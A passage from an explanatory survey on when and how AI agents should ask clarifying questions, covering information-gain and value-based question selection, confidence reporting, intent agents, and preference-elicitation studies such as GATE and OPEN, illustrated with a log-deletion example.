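Many systems choose questions by how much they reduce uncertainty, whatever the consequences. They measure uncertainty by entropy, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip:

$$H(b) = -\sum_\theta b(\theta) \log_2 b(\theta)$$

Expected information gain is the average drop in entropy after an answer:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(b) - \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\,H(b_y)$$

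With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits. A truthful answer removes all of it, so the expected information gain is also 0.97 bits.

Now suppose the developer has asked for a list of the deleted files, and the agent doesn't know whether to name it by date or by server. Each is equally likely, and correcting a wrong name takes one minute. A truthful answer gives one bit of information, slightly more than the answer about the cutoff. But a guess takes only half a minute to correct on average, so that is all the answer saves.

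The same calculation for some variations of the cutoff question shows how far the two measures can diverge:

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Value before asking cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the list, 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| Cutoff, truthful reply | 0.97 | 6 |
| Cutoff, 10% of replies wrong | 0.51 | 1.4 |
| Cutoff, 15% of replies wrong | 0.38 | 0 |
| Cutoff, agent already 95% sure of 30 days | 0.29 | 5 |

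An agent that picks the question expected to yield the most bits of information would ask about the file name first. The last row shows a problem with agents that ask only when their confidence falls below a fixed threshold, say 90%. An agent that is 95% sure would delete the files without asking. Asking would still save five minutes on average, because there is a 5% chance of a very serious mistake.

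### Choosing questions by information gain

Information gain is a sensible measure when the whole task is to identify something. In the game of 20 Questions, one player thinks of a person or thing and the other tries to identify it with a limited number of questions. All wrong guesses are equally bad, and there is no penalty for asking questions up to the limit, so the guesser has to decide what to ask but not whether to ask.

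Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, apply Bayesian experimental design to this game. Statisticians use the same approach to choose the experiment from which they expect to learn most. A language model proposes possible identities and discards any that conflict with earlier answers. It then proposes several questions, and the system estimates the information gain of each and asks the best. Calculating the gain from the answers is easier than calculating it from the identities, and gives the same result in a consistent probability model:

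$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(\text{answer}) - \text{average over } \theta \text{ of } H(\text{answer} \mid \theta)$$

So a good question has an answer that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if the agent knew the identity. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the player already knows that the person is male and was born in the 20th century:

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the identity were known | Information gain |
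|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in Antarctica? | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
| Was he born in the 19th century? | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

Nobody can predict the answer to the metal question, but asking it would do little to identify the person, because the answer would still be unpredictable if the player knew that the person was Elvis Presley. An agent would make the same mistake by asking the developer how fast the logs grow. If the developer would have to guess the growth rate regardless of which cutoff they had in mind, the agent would learn almost nothing about the cutoff from the reply.

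This method raised the success rate in 20 Questions by an average of 37.4 percentage points across a range of models and subjects, compared with simply prompting the model to ask questions. It more than doubled the rate in over half of the setups and lowered it in none. It also improved film recommendations, even when a different model played the person answering. Preferences can be too open-ended for a list of candidates, and GATE addresses this by interviewing users in ordinary conversation. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses the same measure to train an agent to decide when to ask.

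### Choosing questions by value

Dong and colleagues tested the value calculation in a version of 20 Questions with unequal stakes. The agent earned 1 point for identifying an animal from a set of 100, and 10 points for identifying a patient's disease from a set of 15. They also tested it on recommending flights and shopping online from vague requests. They compared it with asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide whether to ask, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold.

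The value calculation matched or beat the best of these other methods in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking, even though the researchers had tuned the other methods separately for each combination. In the mixed guessing game with a very small penalty for asking, its utility was 23% higher than that of the best confidence threshold. The models were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025.

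Dong and colleagues describe the method as parameter-free because it has no threshold to tune, but somebody still has to supply the utilities and the penalty for asking a question. In their game, the rules make a disease worth ten times as much as an animal. Developers don't tell an agent that losing a needed log file would set them back 100 minutes, so the agent has to estimate the figure, and a bad estimate can do as much harm as a bad threshold.

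REVOIR, a system by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, also considers that the user may correct the agent after it acts. It compares the expected result of asking and then acting with that of acting and then being corrected, after subtracting the user's effort from each. The researchers tested it on ambiguous questions, both when the agent's answer ended the conversation and when a simulated user could correct that answer.

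When GPT-5.4-mini ran the system and the user couldn't correct its answer, methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty were almost as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When a smaller model ran the system and the user could make corrections, REVOIR reduced the total number of questions and corrections, while every other method in that comparison increased it.

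REVOIR also planned cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. An agent that always asked scored about six points lower than REVOIR. REVOIR got these scores with examples of other users' preferences in its prompt. Without them, it satisfied 50% to 52%, about the same as the agent that always asked, but with an eleventh of the questions. Choosing questions by value therefore mainly reduced the number of questions, and the examples account for most of the gain in satisfied preferences over always asking.

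Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that giving a model more time to reason did not lead it to make such trade-offs by itself. With an ordinary prompt to reason and then act, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at any reasoning effort above "low", and its accuracy improved little and unevenly. The extra reasoning seemed to go into writing a better answer to whichever reading the model had chosen. Other reasoning models showed similar trends.

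Both value-based systems look only one question ahead, which can make them stop asking too soon. Suppose the developer wants a folder deleted only if a data migration has finished and a client has signed off, and each has a 50% chance of being true. Wrongly deleting the folder carries a loss of 100, and needlessly keeping it a loss of 10. After a "yes" to just one question, deletion would still have a 50% chance of being wrong, so the agent would keep the folder anyway and the question has no value by itself. The two answers together would reduce the expected loss by 2.5, but an agent that scores one question at a time would never ask the first.

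### Asking a model how sure it is

All these calculations need probabilities, and the easiest way to get them is to have the model state its confidence as a number. But stating its confidence doesn't make the agent ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports the same gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it that the CLAM experiments found in 2022. Giving the models retrieved documents widened the gap.

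A single confidence score also mixes different kinds of doubt. An agent looking for "a shirt" may be unsure because the shop has 400 similar shirts, or because the user never mentioned a colour. It needs to search more carefully in the first case and ask the user in the second. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the agent report two separate scores at every step, one for its confidence that the next action will help and one for its doubt about the request. A doubt score of 0 means that only one reading is possible, 0.5 that the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 that crucial details are missing. The agent must ask if its doubt score is 0.5 or higher.

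Matsnev tested this on online shopping and simulated household tasks, and made half of the requests vague by deleting details. The comparison agents gave a single confidence score, and in one version they could see their earlier scores. Their prompt told them to ask if the goal was ambiguous, but they did not have to ask, whatever their score. In the table, precision is the share of the agent's requests for clarification that came on vague tasks, and recall is the share of vague tasks on which it asked. The figures are averages over five models, and the last row shows what an agent would score if it asked every time.

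| Method | Shopping: precision | Recall | F1 | Household: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 26% | 14% | 18% | 72% | 34% | 39% |
| One score, earlier scores visible | 27% | 19% | 21% | 71% | 41% | 50% |
| Separate score for the request | 45% | 48% | 46% | 71% | 70% | 68% |
| Always ask | 50% | 100% | 67% | 50% | 100% | 67% |

The separate score made agents ask on far more of the vague tasks. But the improvement may not come from separating the two kinds of doubt, because the new prompt also required the agent to ask when the score exceeded a threshold and told it to consider whether a real user would accept any of the options. A fairer comparison would apply the same rule and advice to a single score.

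In the last row, the best method barely beat an always-ask agent on household tasks and did much worse on shopping tasks. The labels may partly explain the shopping result. Even a complete shopping request usually leaves something open, so some questions that counted as unnecessary may have been reasonable.

The scores depended heavily on the threshold. GPT-5.1 asked on 48% of the vague household tasks at a threshold of 0.5 and on only 4% at 0.75. Its stated confidence in its actions was also much too high. Under all three methods and on all five benchmarks, the average gap between its confidence and its success rate was 24 to 66 percentage points. On one benchmark, combining a run's confidence scores seemed to predict failure very well, but random numbers predicted it about as well, because failed runs had more steps and the formula gave longer runs a lower score whatever the numbers were.

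Reporting doubt may also distract the agent from its work. Matsnev found runs in which the agent reasoned at length about whether the request was complete and then hardly at all about what to do. The average success rate fell from 28.6% with one score to 27.0% with the separate score, a drop small enough to be partly chance, since Matsnev ran each combination once on 100 tasks. GPT-5.1's success rate fell much further on a set of realistic website tasks, from 32.1% to 19.2%.

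### A separate agent that looks for gaps

If checking for missing information interferes with an agent's work, a second agent could do the checking. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) built such a system for programming tasks. One agent explores and edits the code, while an "intent agent" follows its progress and decides whether the instructions are missing something. They tested the system on a version of SWE-bench Verified with details removed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two agents solved 69.4% of the problems, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions. A revised abstract of the paper reports 69.4% across proprietary and open-weight models.

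A blog post, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), summarises further results from the June revision:

| Setup | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Details removed, no questions | 54.8% | – |
| Single agent that may ask | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Separate intent agent | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Full information | 70.4% | 72.8% |

Removing the details lowered Claude's score by 15.6 points, and the separate agent recovered 14.6 of them. According to the blog post, this system asked on 68.8% of the tasks, with about three questions on each. It solved 76.9% of the remaining tasks, close to the 77.6% solved by the agent without questions, so not asking there seems to have done very little harm. Kimi asked on 87% of the tasks, averaging 8.7 questions, but its overall score was no higher.

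The post also reports that Claude with a separate intent agent asked 42% of its questions early in the task and 43% in the middle, while the single agent asked 44% of its questions late. By then, the agent may have written code that depends on a wrong guess.

These results might be worse in practice, for two reasons. Claude solved more than half of the problems without the missing details, so it could either guess many of those details or already knew them, since frontier models have memorised much of SWE-bench Verified. The overall solve rate also doesn't measure how many of the questions were necessary.

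### Disagreement between samples

We can have a model attempt the task several times and compare the results, instead of asking it how sure it is. If three programs written from the same request behave differently, the request may be ambiguous. ClarifyGPT, a method from 2024, runs sampled programs on the same inputs and asks a question when their outputs differ. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) applies the idea to conversation by showing a model several of its own possible replies before it decides whether to answer, ask or decline.

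Two programs can also differ because one of them has a bug. In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to rule this out by testing each question separately. For a question such as "Should the search ignore capital letters?", their system writes two plausible answers, generates three programs for each, and runs all six on at least seven inputs. It keeps the question if at least two of the three programs for one answer agree on an output and at least two of the three for the other answer agree on a different output. Before this test, the system discards questions that the instructions already answer, and after every reply it checks whether the remaining questions are still necessary.

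Fang and colleagues compared this with three other methods on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones, letting the agent ask up to five questions per task. A question counted as correct if it matched a question on the benchmark's list that the agent hadn't already covered. The table shows averages over four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
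|---|---|---|---|
| Let the model decide | 42% | 19% | 25% |
| Separate intent agent | 33% | 24% | 27% |
| Disagreement between programs (ClarifyGPT) | 17% | 28% | 20% |
| CONTRA | 45% | 38% | 41% |

Disagreement between programs found more of the necessary questions than the other two older methods, but five out of six of its questions were unnecessary. Its recall ranged from 37% with GPT-5-mini to 18% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A likely reason is that some models' samples all use the same reading of the request even though the user might have meant something else, so their agreement is no evidence that the request is clear.

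The separate intent agent did much worse here than Edwards and Schuster's results suggest, beating the simplest method by only two points. Fang and colleagues ran the comparison and were promoting a rival method, so the exact size of the difference deserves some caution. The tests also differed, since Edwards and Schuster measured solved problems, whereas Fang and colleagues counted questions that matched a fixed list. Edwards and Schuster's agent could also learn about gaps while exploring a large body of code.

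CONTRA's results show that choosing good questions is much harder than thinking of them. After about four rounds of brainstorming, its candidates included most of the questions on the list, along with many useless ones. The questions that passed its checks before the conversation began covered 50% of the list, but only 22% of them were correct. Choosing among them during the conversation raised the share that were correct to 45% but lowered coverage of the list to 38%.

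The program comparison is a rough version of the value calculation, since it keeps a question only if the answer would change what the agent builds. It doesn't measure how much the change matters, so it would keep both a question about the date format and one about the rule for deleting customer records.

### Doubt about each part of a tool call

An agent that works through tools can also track its uncertainty about each argument of a tool call separately. A command to delete logs, for example, might need a folder, a cutoff and a choice between archiving and permanent deletion. Three possible folders, two cutoffs and two methods make twelve complete commands. If the arguments are independent, the agent can track seven probabilities, one for each option, instead of twelve, and see which argument is uncertain. It can then ask "30 days or a year?" without mentioning the folder, which it may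 already know.

Suri and colleagues (2025) developed this kind of structured uncertainty in SAGE-Agent. According to Matsnev, they used it to guide the training of a small, three-billion-parameter model, rewarding the model according to how certain it was, and its clarification accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2%. Because this result combines structured uncertainty with training, it doesn't show how much a larger model would gain from structured uncertainty without training.

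Treating arguments as independent can also mislead the agent. A developer who wants permanent deletion may be more likely to mean the one-year cutoff, since they would want to be careful with files they can't recover. In that case, an answer about one argument should change the probabilities for the other. Checking only the tool's arguments can also miss ambiguities in the request. If the deletion tool has no option to exclude files, nothing in the tool call would prompt the agent to ask about the audit logs.

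### Why an uncertain agent has a reason to ask

Assistance games, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, provide a theoretical argument for building agents this way. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a reward that depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The machine has no separate goal, so to do well it has to learn what the person wants from what they say and do.

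In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' version for language-model agents, the user makes a request, and then the agent and user take turns. The agent can ask a question, act in the outside world or give an answer. When the conversation ends, both receive the same reward, which is based on how well the result fits the user's intent, minus the effort the user spent reading, replying and correcting mistakes. The agent asks whenever doing so would increase this reward, so it doesn't need a separate instruction to ask questions.

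The argument depends on the result that, leaving aside the burden of asking, a truthful answer can't make the expected outcome worse, because the agent could ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. A question has positive value if some answer would lead the agent to a better action, and zero value otherwise. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this for questions that leave the available actions and their consequences unchanged. So an agent that is unsure between intents calling for different actions has a reason to ask, and the reason becomes stronger as mistakes become more serious.

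This makes uncertainty about the goal useful for safety. An agent that was certain of its goal would treat a question, a correction or a refusal only as a delay. But the expected outcomes in this argument are based on the agent's own probabilities. If those are wrong, an agent can follow the theory perfectly and still not ask when it should.

### When the agent is confidently wrong

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.6 for "30 days", but the agent assigns it 0.99. The agent then calculates that deleting everything older than 30 days has an expected loss of 0.01 × 100 = 1 minute. No answer can save more than that, so the agent doesn't ask a question that would take two minutes of the developer's time. Using the probability the evidence supports, the expected loss is 0.4 × 100 = 40 minutes. A better formula for choosing questions wouldn't have helped, because the error was in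 the probabilities.

Choudhury and colleagues found that possible answers sampled from a model were usually heavily concentrated on a few, even with careful prompting. GPT-4o also became certain too early and proposed candidates that contradicted answers it had already received, and both problems grew as the conversation went on. To address this, they prompt for varied candidates, reject those that contradict earlier answers, and give the rest equal probability. Equal probabilities prevent false certainty among the candidates, but they also discard good evidence that one reading is more likely than another.

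Asking may not reveal the user's intent if it isn't among the possibilities the agent is considering. Suppose a developer wants to delete only the files left over from the old server, and the agent asks, "Older than 30 days, or older than a year?" A developer who can reply freely may say "neither". But Dong and colleagues restrict their system to questions with a fixed set of answers so that it can calculate the probability of each, and BED-LLM also uses multiple choice. If the choices are fixed, a busy developer might pick "a year" as the closest option. The agent's entropy then falls to zero, the best possible result by that measure, but the agent deletes year-old files from a server that the developer never meant it to touch.

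Adding "something else" to every list of options lets the user reject the listed ones, and an agent that always reserves some probability for an unlisted intent can't become completely certain. But the agent can't properly calculate the value of that option, because the action the unlisted intent would call for and the harm a mistake would do are both unknown. Someone has to set this probability in advance, and setting it too high would make the agent ask about everything.

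An unstated limit, such as the rule about the audit logs, is even harder to handle because the agent may leave it out of both its candidate interpretations and its penalties. If the agent assigns no penalty to deleting those logs, every further question has zero value once it knows the cutoff.

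## GATE: eliciting preferences in open-ended dialogue

When the agent's list of intents leaves out a preference, such as keeping the audit logs, the developer may not think of it either until something prompts them. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) proposed that the model interview the person in ordinary language, which they called generative active task elicitation (GATE). Elicitation means drawing out a person's preferences by asking questions or showing examples for the person to judge.

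GATE has a broader aim than most clarifying questions. The model is meant to learn a person's judgments about a whole class of cases, such as which articles they would like to read, so that it can judge new cases for them.

### Weighing effort against accuracy

Li and colleagues treat a person's preferences as a function $f$ that gives their judgement of any case $x$. For a developer who is clearing a disk, $x$ might be a file and $f(x)$ the decision to delete or keep it. The interview produces a specification $s$, which is everything the model has to work from, and the model uses it to make its own judgements, $\hat{f}(s)$. The best method is the one with the lowest average value, across users, of

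$$\alpha \cdot C(s) + \beta \cdot A(f, \hat{f}(s))$$

$C$ is the person's effort, for example the number of words they typed. $A$ is the distance between the model's judgements and the person's, so $A = 0$ means perfect agreement. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how much each counts.

Suppose a developer can write 200 words and leave the agent wrong about 10% of files, or write 20 words and leave it wrong about 15%. If avoiding one percentage point of error is worth typing 10 words, the long description totals 200 + 100 = 300 and the short one totals 20 + 150 = 170, so the short one is better. If avoiding a point of error is worth 50 words, the totals are 700 and 770, so the long one is better.

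Li and colleagues gave every method five minutes and compared how well the model then matched the person's preferences. They didn't choose values for these weights or train a model to minimise the sum.

### Where GATE fits

Ways of specifying a task differ in whether the person gives examples or free text, and in whether the system can choose its next question in light of earlier answers:

| | Passive | Interactive |
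|---|---|---|
| Examples | Supervised learning: the person labels a set of examples | Active learning: the system picks which example the person labels next |
| Free text | Prompting: the person writes a description | GATE: the model asks questions and the person replies in their own words |

Active learning normally draws examples from a fixed pool that somebody has to assemble first. With GATE, the model writes its own examples and questions, which can cover cases nobody has collected. Prompting is as flexible as GATE, but the person writing the prompt has to anticipate every difficult case without help.

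### Three ways to question a person

Li and colleagues gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, a description of the topic and all the questions and answers so far, and told it to write the most informative next question. They tested three kinds of question.

With generated examples, the model invents a case for the person to judge. In a dialogue about email addresses, it asked whether to accept one with a plus sign and the word "alias" before the @. The participant said no, but accepted an address with an underscore and a hyphen, and then one with a subdomain, although they found its "example.com" part a bit strange.

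Yes-or-no questions can be more abstract. In a dialogue about when it's ethical to steal a loaf of bread, the model asked about stealing to feed a starving child, and the participant said yes, because it would help a child in need. It then asked about someone who could afford the bread but found the shop closed. The participant said no, because breaking in would damage the shop.

Open questions let the person decide what the answer covers. When the model asked one participant which online communities they took part in and why, they said they used Reddit because they could tailor it very precisely and disliked generic feeds. The model then asked which Reddit forums they visited and what they found engaging there.

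For the log files, the model might ask "Would you delete this 14-month-old record of customer logins?", "Do you have to keep any logs for legal reasons?" or "What do you use the old logs for?" The first two help only if the model thinks of audit logs. The third gives the developer a chance to mention audit logs, but the developer might not do so.

In a revised version of the paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) say they also tried unrestricted conversation. The model repeated itself, became incoherent, or followed the latest reply and lost track of the task, so they kept to one kind of question per dialogue.

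### The experiment

The researchers preregistered their plan for the experiment and analysis. They recruited 388 people, mostly through the online research platform Prolific, and gave each of them one of three topics: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Each participant spent up to five minutes with one method and then judged a fixed set of 16 articles, 28 situations involving bread, or 54 email addresses.

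Some participants wrote a description of their preferences instead of answering questions. For the articles, two more groups labelled real news stories. One group's stories were chosen at random, and the other's were drawn in turn from 15 clusters of similar stories. The second group was the active-learning comparison, but it was a fairly weak example of an interactive method because the choice of stories didn't depend on the person's answers. In trials with simulated people, other ways of choosing the stories did no better. The study had 14 groups in total, each with 19 to 31 people.

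GPT-4 then predicted each participant's judgements from what they had written. If it gave a probability of 0.8 that the person would say yes, it scored 0.8 if they did and 0.2 if they didn't. Li and colleagues calculated how much the average score had risen after each minute of dialogue, and used the area under the resulting curve as their main measure. For example, over five minutes, a method that raises the score by 0.10 in the first minute and then adds nothing has an area of 0.45, while one that raises it steadily to the same 0.10 has an area of 0.25.

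### What the dialogues achieved

GATE did better than written descriptions in 6 of 10 settings on the final score and in 7 of 10 on the time-based score. Three kinds of question on three topics make only nine settings, so it isn't clear what the tenth is. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions on every topic. The next table shows which differences on the time-based score were statistically significant.

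| Topic | GATE compared with asking nothing | GATE compared with a written description |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Better with all three kinds of question | Better with open questions |
| Stealing bread | Better with all three kinds of question | No significant difference |
| Email addresses | Better only with generated examples | Better with open questions |

For email, GPT-4's predictions were significantly better with open questions than with written descriptions, but not significantly better than with no information about the person. This is because the written descriptions made its predictions slightly worse than having no information. For bread, each group had only about 30 people, which Li and colleagues say was too few to establish a difference, so the result doesn't show that an interview and a written description work equally well.

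GATE generally still led on the final score, but fewer of its advantages were significant. Li and colleagues conclude that the dialogues reach a good result quickly and then stagnate, so continuing them may not be worthwhile.

The scoring method rewards overconfidence. If a model has good reason to think there is a 70% chance of a yes, reporting 0.7 gives it an expected score of 0.58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while reporting 1.0 gives it 0.70. A dialogue could therefore raise the score by making GPT-4 more certain, even if GPT-4 was no better at telling which articles the person would like. Li and colleagues also calculated a measure that depends only on whether the model gives higher probabilities to the cases the person accepted than to those they rejected. The general pattern was the same, but the gains were smaller and varied more, so it was harder to establish that they were real.

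Participants rated the dialogues as no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes-or-no questions.

### When stated rules contradict later judgements

One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but then accepted "user@domain.edu" in the test. GPT-4, following the written rule, would have rejected it. Li and colleagues suggest that contradictions like this are one reason the descriptions made predictions worse, though they can't rule out chance.

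People also overestimated how complete their descriptions were. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' average rating of how well they had covered their preferences about articles fell from 5.3 to 3.9 after they saw the test cases. For bread, it fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

The email participant had probably forgotten about university addresses, in which case the later judgement is the better guide. But a judgement can be careless. If a developer tells an agent to keep every audit log and then marks one for deletion in a list of 40 files, the agent should probably ask about that file before treating the rule as wrong.

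An apparent contradiction can also be the model's mistake. Another participant, asked whether an address should contain at least one full stop after the @, said no, and later accepted "user@domain.edu". These answers are consistent, since a person can think a full stop unnecessary and still allow one. The newer GPT-4o predicted that the participant would reject the address, and seems to have taken the first answer to mean that full stops weren't allowed. The 2025 version attributes the wrong prediction to the first answer, which it calls noisy.

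### Simulated people

Li and colleagues also tested whether simulated people could replace the participants. They gave GPT-4 short personas, such as a junior surgeon who runs marathons, a follower of Kant's ethics, or someone with a precise technical rule for email addresses, and had it answer the same kinds of questions. Methods that worked better with the personas generally also worked better with people for articles and email addresses, but not for the moral question of stealing bread. Li and colleagues suggest that one line about Kant may not capture the subtleties of a person's moral views.

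This matters because most research on clarifying questions relies on simulated users. A simulated user with a list of facts to reveal, as in HiL-Bench, is closer to the email persona than to the moral one. *TO-GATE* (2025), a later method for training models to elicit preferences, was developed on conversations that GPT-4 generated, and the paper notes that conversations with people could differ slightly.

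### OPEN: adding a model of the person's preferences

In GATE, GPT-4 chose its questions without calculating how informative the answers would be. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) added that calculation in a system called OPEN, described in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*. All four GATE researchers worked on OPEN, so its results aren't an independent check on GATE.

In OPEN, a language model first lists ten features that might matter to the person, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. A separate statistical model then estimates a weight for each feature, positive if the person likes it and negative if they don't. This model tracks many possible sets of weights at once. Each question offers two options with two features each, and the system chooses the pair with the highest expected information gain. The language model turns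 the pair into an ordinary question with two sample articles, and the person's answer is used to update the weights.

The value of an option is the sum of its features' weights, and the probability that the person prefers option $a$ to option $b$ is

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{value of } a \,-\, \text{value of } b)}}$$

Suppose a reader's weights are 2 for science, −1 for politics, 0.5 for sport and −0.5 for celebrities. An article about science and politics has a value of 1, and one about a sports celebrity has a value of 0, so the reader would choose the first about 73% of the time. The comparison helps show whether the reader's interest in science outweighs their dislike of politics, which they might find hard to put into words.

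Handa and colleagues tested OPEN with about 40 people per condition, who answered questions for five minutes and then chose one *New York Times* article from each of 15 pairs. OPEN predicted their choices better than the methods that relied on GPT-4 alone. Its comparisons were more useful than those GPT-4 generated alone, and its statistical model made better predictions than GPT-4 from the same answers. The results were much worse when participants had to interpret the raw lists of features themselves.

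However, when GPT-4 made all the predictions, its own open questions worked far better than either set of comparisons. This supports GATE's use of free-text answers, which OPEN's statistical model can't use. The result also suggests that GPT-4 was better at asking for preferences than at weighing them against each other.

The researchers also asked participants to rank the ten features by importance. These rankings predicted participants' choices less accurately than the weights OPEN had learned, which fits the finding that people's written rules for email addresses didn't match their judgements. Part of the difference comes from the ranking format, though, because OPEN's predictions also got worse when the researchers reduced its weights to a ranking.

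*VISTA* (2026) uses a similar method to choose survey questions. It selects the question expected to help most in predicting the answers the system needs, and stops when the best remaining question is expected to help only a small fraction as much as the first. People whose early answers are informative may therefore get fewer questions.

### Longer interviews

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for two hours each, then built a simulation of each person from the interview. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), these simulations scored about 85% on a large social survey, compared with about 70% for simulations that had only demographic information. Each score is the simulation's accuracy divided by how consistently people repeated their own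 answers two weeks later. If someone gives the same answer 80% of the time, a score of 85% means that the simulation matches 68% of their answers.

Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, found no such benefit for decisions. Forty-six adults typed answers to ten broad questions about their lives and three to five follow-ups that the model based on those answers. They then responded to 25 dilemmas in which reasonable people could choose differently. GPT-5 tried to predict their responses:

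| Information about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 39.2% |
| Answers to the ten broad questions | 39.5% |
| Whole interview | 40.0% |
| Interviewer's summary | 38.8% |
| None, always predicting the other participants' most common answer | 40.7% |

With so few participants, the study could have missed a small benefit, but the results rule out a gain of more than about three percentage points. Su and colleagues then had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, look for the cause. For 85% of the wrong predictions it examined, it found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. A second model mostly agreed, though no person checked the labels. The follow-ups did help GPT-5 guess how participants had described their personality type, but the interviews contained little about how the person would decide a particular case.

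GATE probably differs in that GPT-4 asked people about stealing bread and then predicted their views on the same subject. An agent is unlikely to learn which log files a developer would delete by asking about their general attitude to risk.

The same study raises doubts about how much adapting questions to earlier answers helps. For 26 participants, Su and colleagues replaced the tailored follow-ups with four fixed ones, and accuracy was nearly the same, at 39.4% compared with 40.2%. They cite a preregistered comparison from 2026 in which adaptive AI interviews predicted people's marketing ratings no better than fixed questionnaires, and another study in which adaptive questions helped only when there were few of them. GATE's experiment couldn't test whether adapting the questions helped, because no group answered a fixed list. Its advantage over written descriptions may have come mainly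 from asking people specific questions, whether or not they were adapted.

### Results with newer models

Li and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment for the 2025 version. Mixtral, an open model they tested in early 2024, performed about as well as GPT-4 at both asking and predicting, but they tested it only on articles. When GPT-4o made predictions from the original dialogues, open questions about articles still did significantly better than written descriptions and both ways of labelling news stories. The results for bread were similar, but for email addresses the advantage weakened and open questions fell behind.

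The finding about articles held when the model changed, but the one about email addresses depends on which model reads the answers. GPT-4 still wrote the questions in the GPT-4o test, so the test doesn't show whether newer models ask better ones. A current model might well avoid GPT-4o's mistake about the full stop, but a model that reads better would also get more out of a written description, so GATE's lead could shrink or grow. Su and colleagues used much newer models but a different kind of interview, so their result neither repeats nor contradicts GATE's.

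### How questions influence answers

An interviewer's questions determine what the person thinks about. After a participant told Mixtral that they liked post-apocalyptic fiction, it asked about almost nothing else. More than ten questions later, the participant asked to talk about running, and Mixtral asked whether they had read any articles on how running builds resilience for emergencies. In the OPEN study, a participant who had answered GPT-4's open questions complained that the chatbot seemed to have "its own 'agenda'". OPEN's comparisons are even more restrictive, because readers can't mention interests outside the ten features.

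Questions might also change what people want. To check, Li and colleagues compared the share of people who said yes to each test case after a GATE dialogue with the share who said yes after writing a description. The shares were similar, so the researchers concluded that the dialogues hadn't shifted people's preferences. This is evidence against large shifts in one direction, but the comparison would miss individual changes that cancelled out. It also can't detect any effect of thinking about the topic for several minutes, since both groups did that. Participants said that the dialogues raised issues they hadn't considered, especially about bread and email addresses, and it would be a little surprising if this hadn't changed anyone's mind.

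There is better evidence that questions change how people treat the result. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. Those who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones.

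Some of this may be because their recommendations fit their preferences better, which left them less to complain about. But better fit can't explain why, within the group that answered questions, people were more likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision they had been asked about. For example, if the assistant asks whether someone wants to install the lock themselves or hire an installer, and they choose an installer, they might then overlook that the installer can't come within the required week.

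An agent that asks a developer about the cutoff date could create the same problem. The developer sees the correct cutoff in the agent's plan and may not notice that the plan also deletes the audit logs. The agent should therefore repeat the known limits when it presents the plan, and shouldn't take the developer's satisfaction as evidence that the plan is right.

### From short dialogues to long tasks

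GATE's participants judged short, separate cases on a single topic, and every mistake counted the same. An agent clearing a server makes a series of connected decisions, and one wrong deletion can matter more than fifty correct ones. Many of the gaps in its instructions appear only after it has started work, as in HiL-Bench, so an interview beforehand would not reveal them. Li and colleagues left software design, a more complex setting, for future work.

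Later interview studies come closer in some respects. *LLMREI* (2025) had models interview people about what they needed from new software, and about half of the models' questions depended strongly on earlier answers. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) used five AI interviewers to question 450 people for up to 30 minutes each about subjects such as weight management and the use of AI at work. But both studies gathered information for people to use later, and no agent had to act on the answers.

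GATE seems most useful for preferences that apply to many tasks. In the earlier example, the developer lost six minutes on average when the agent guessed the cutoff for old log files, so a five-minute interview would barely be worthwhile for one deletion. If the agent clears the same server every week, the interview takes about six seconds per deletion when spread over a year, as long as the developer's rules stay the same.

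## Training models to ask better questions

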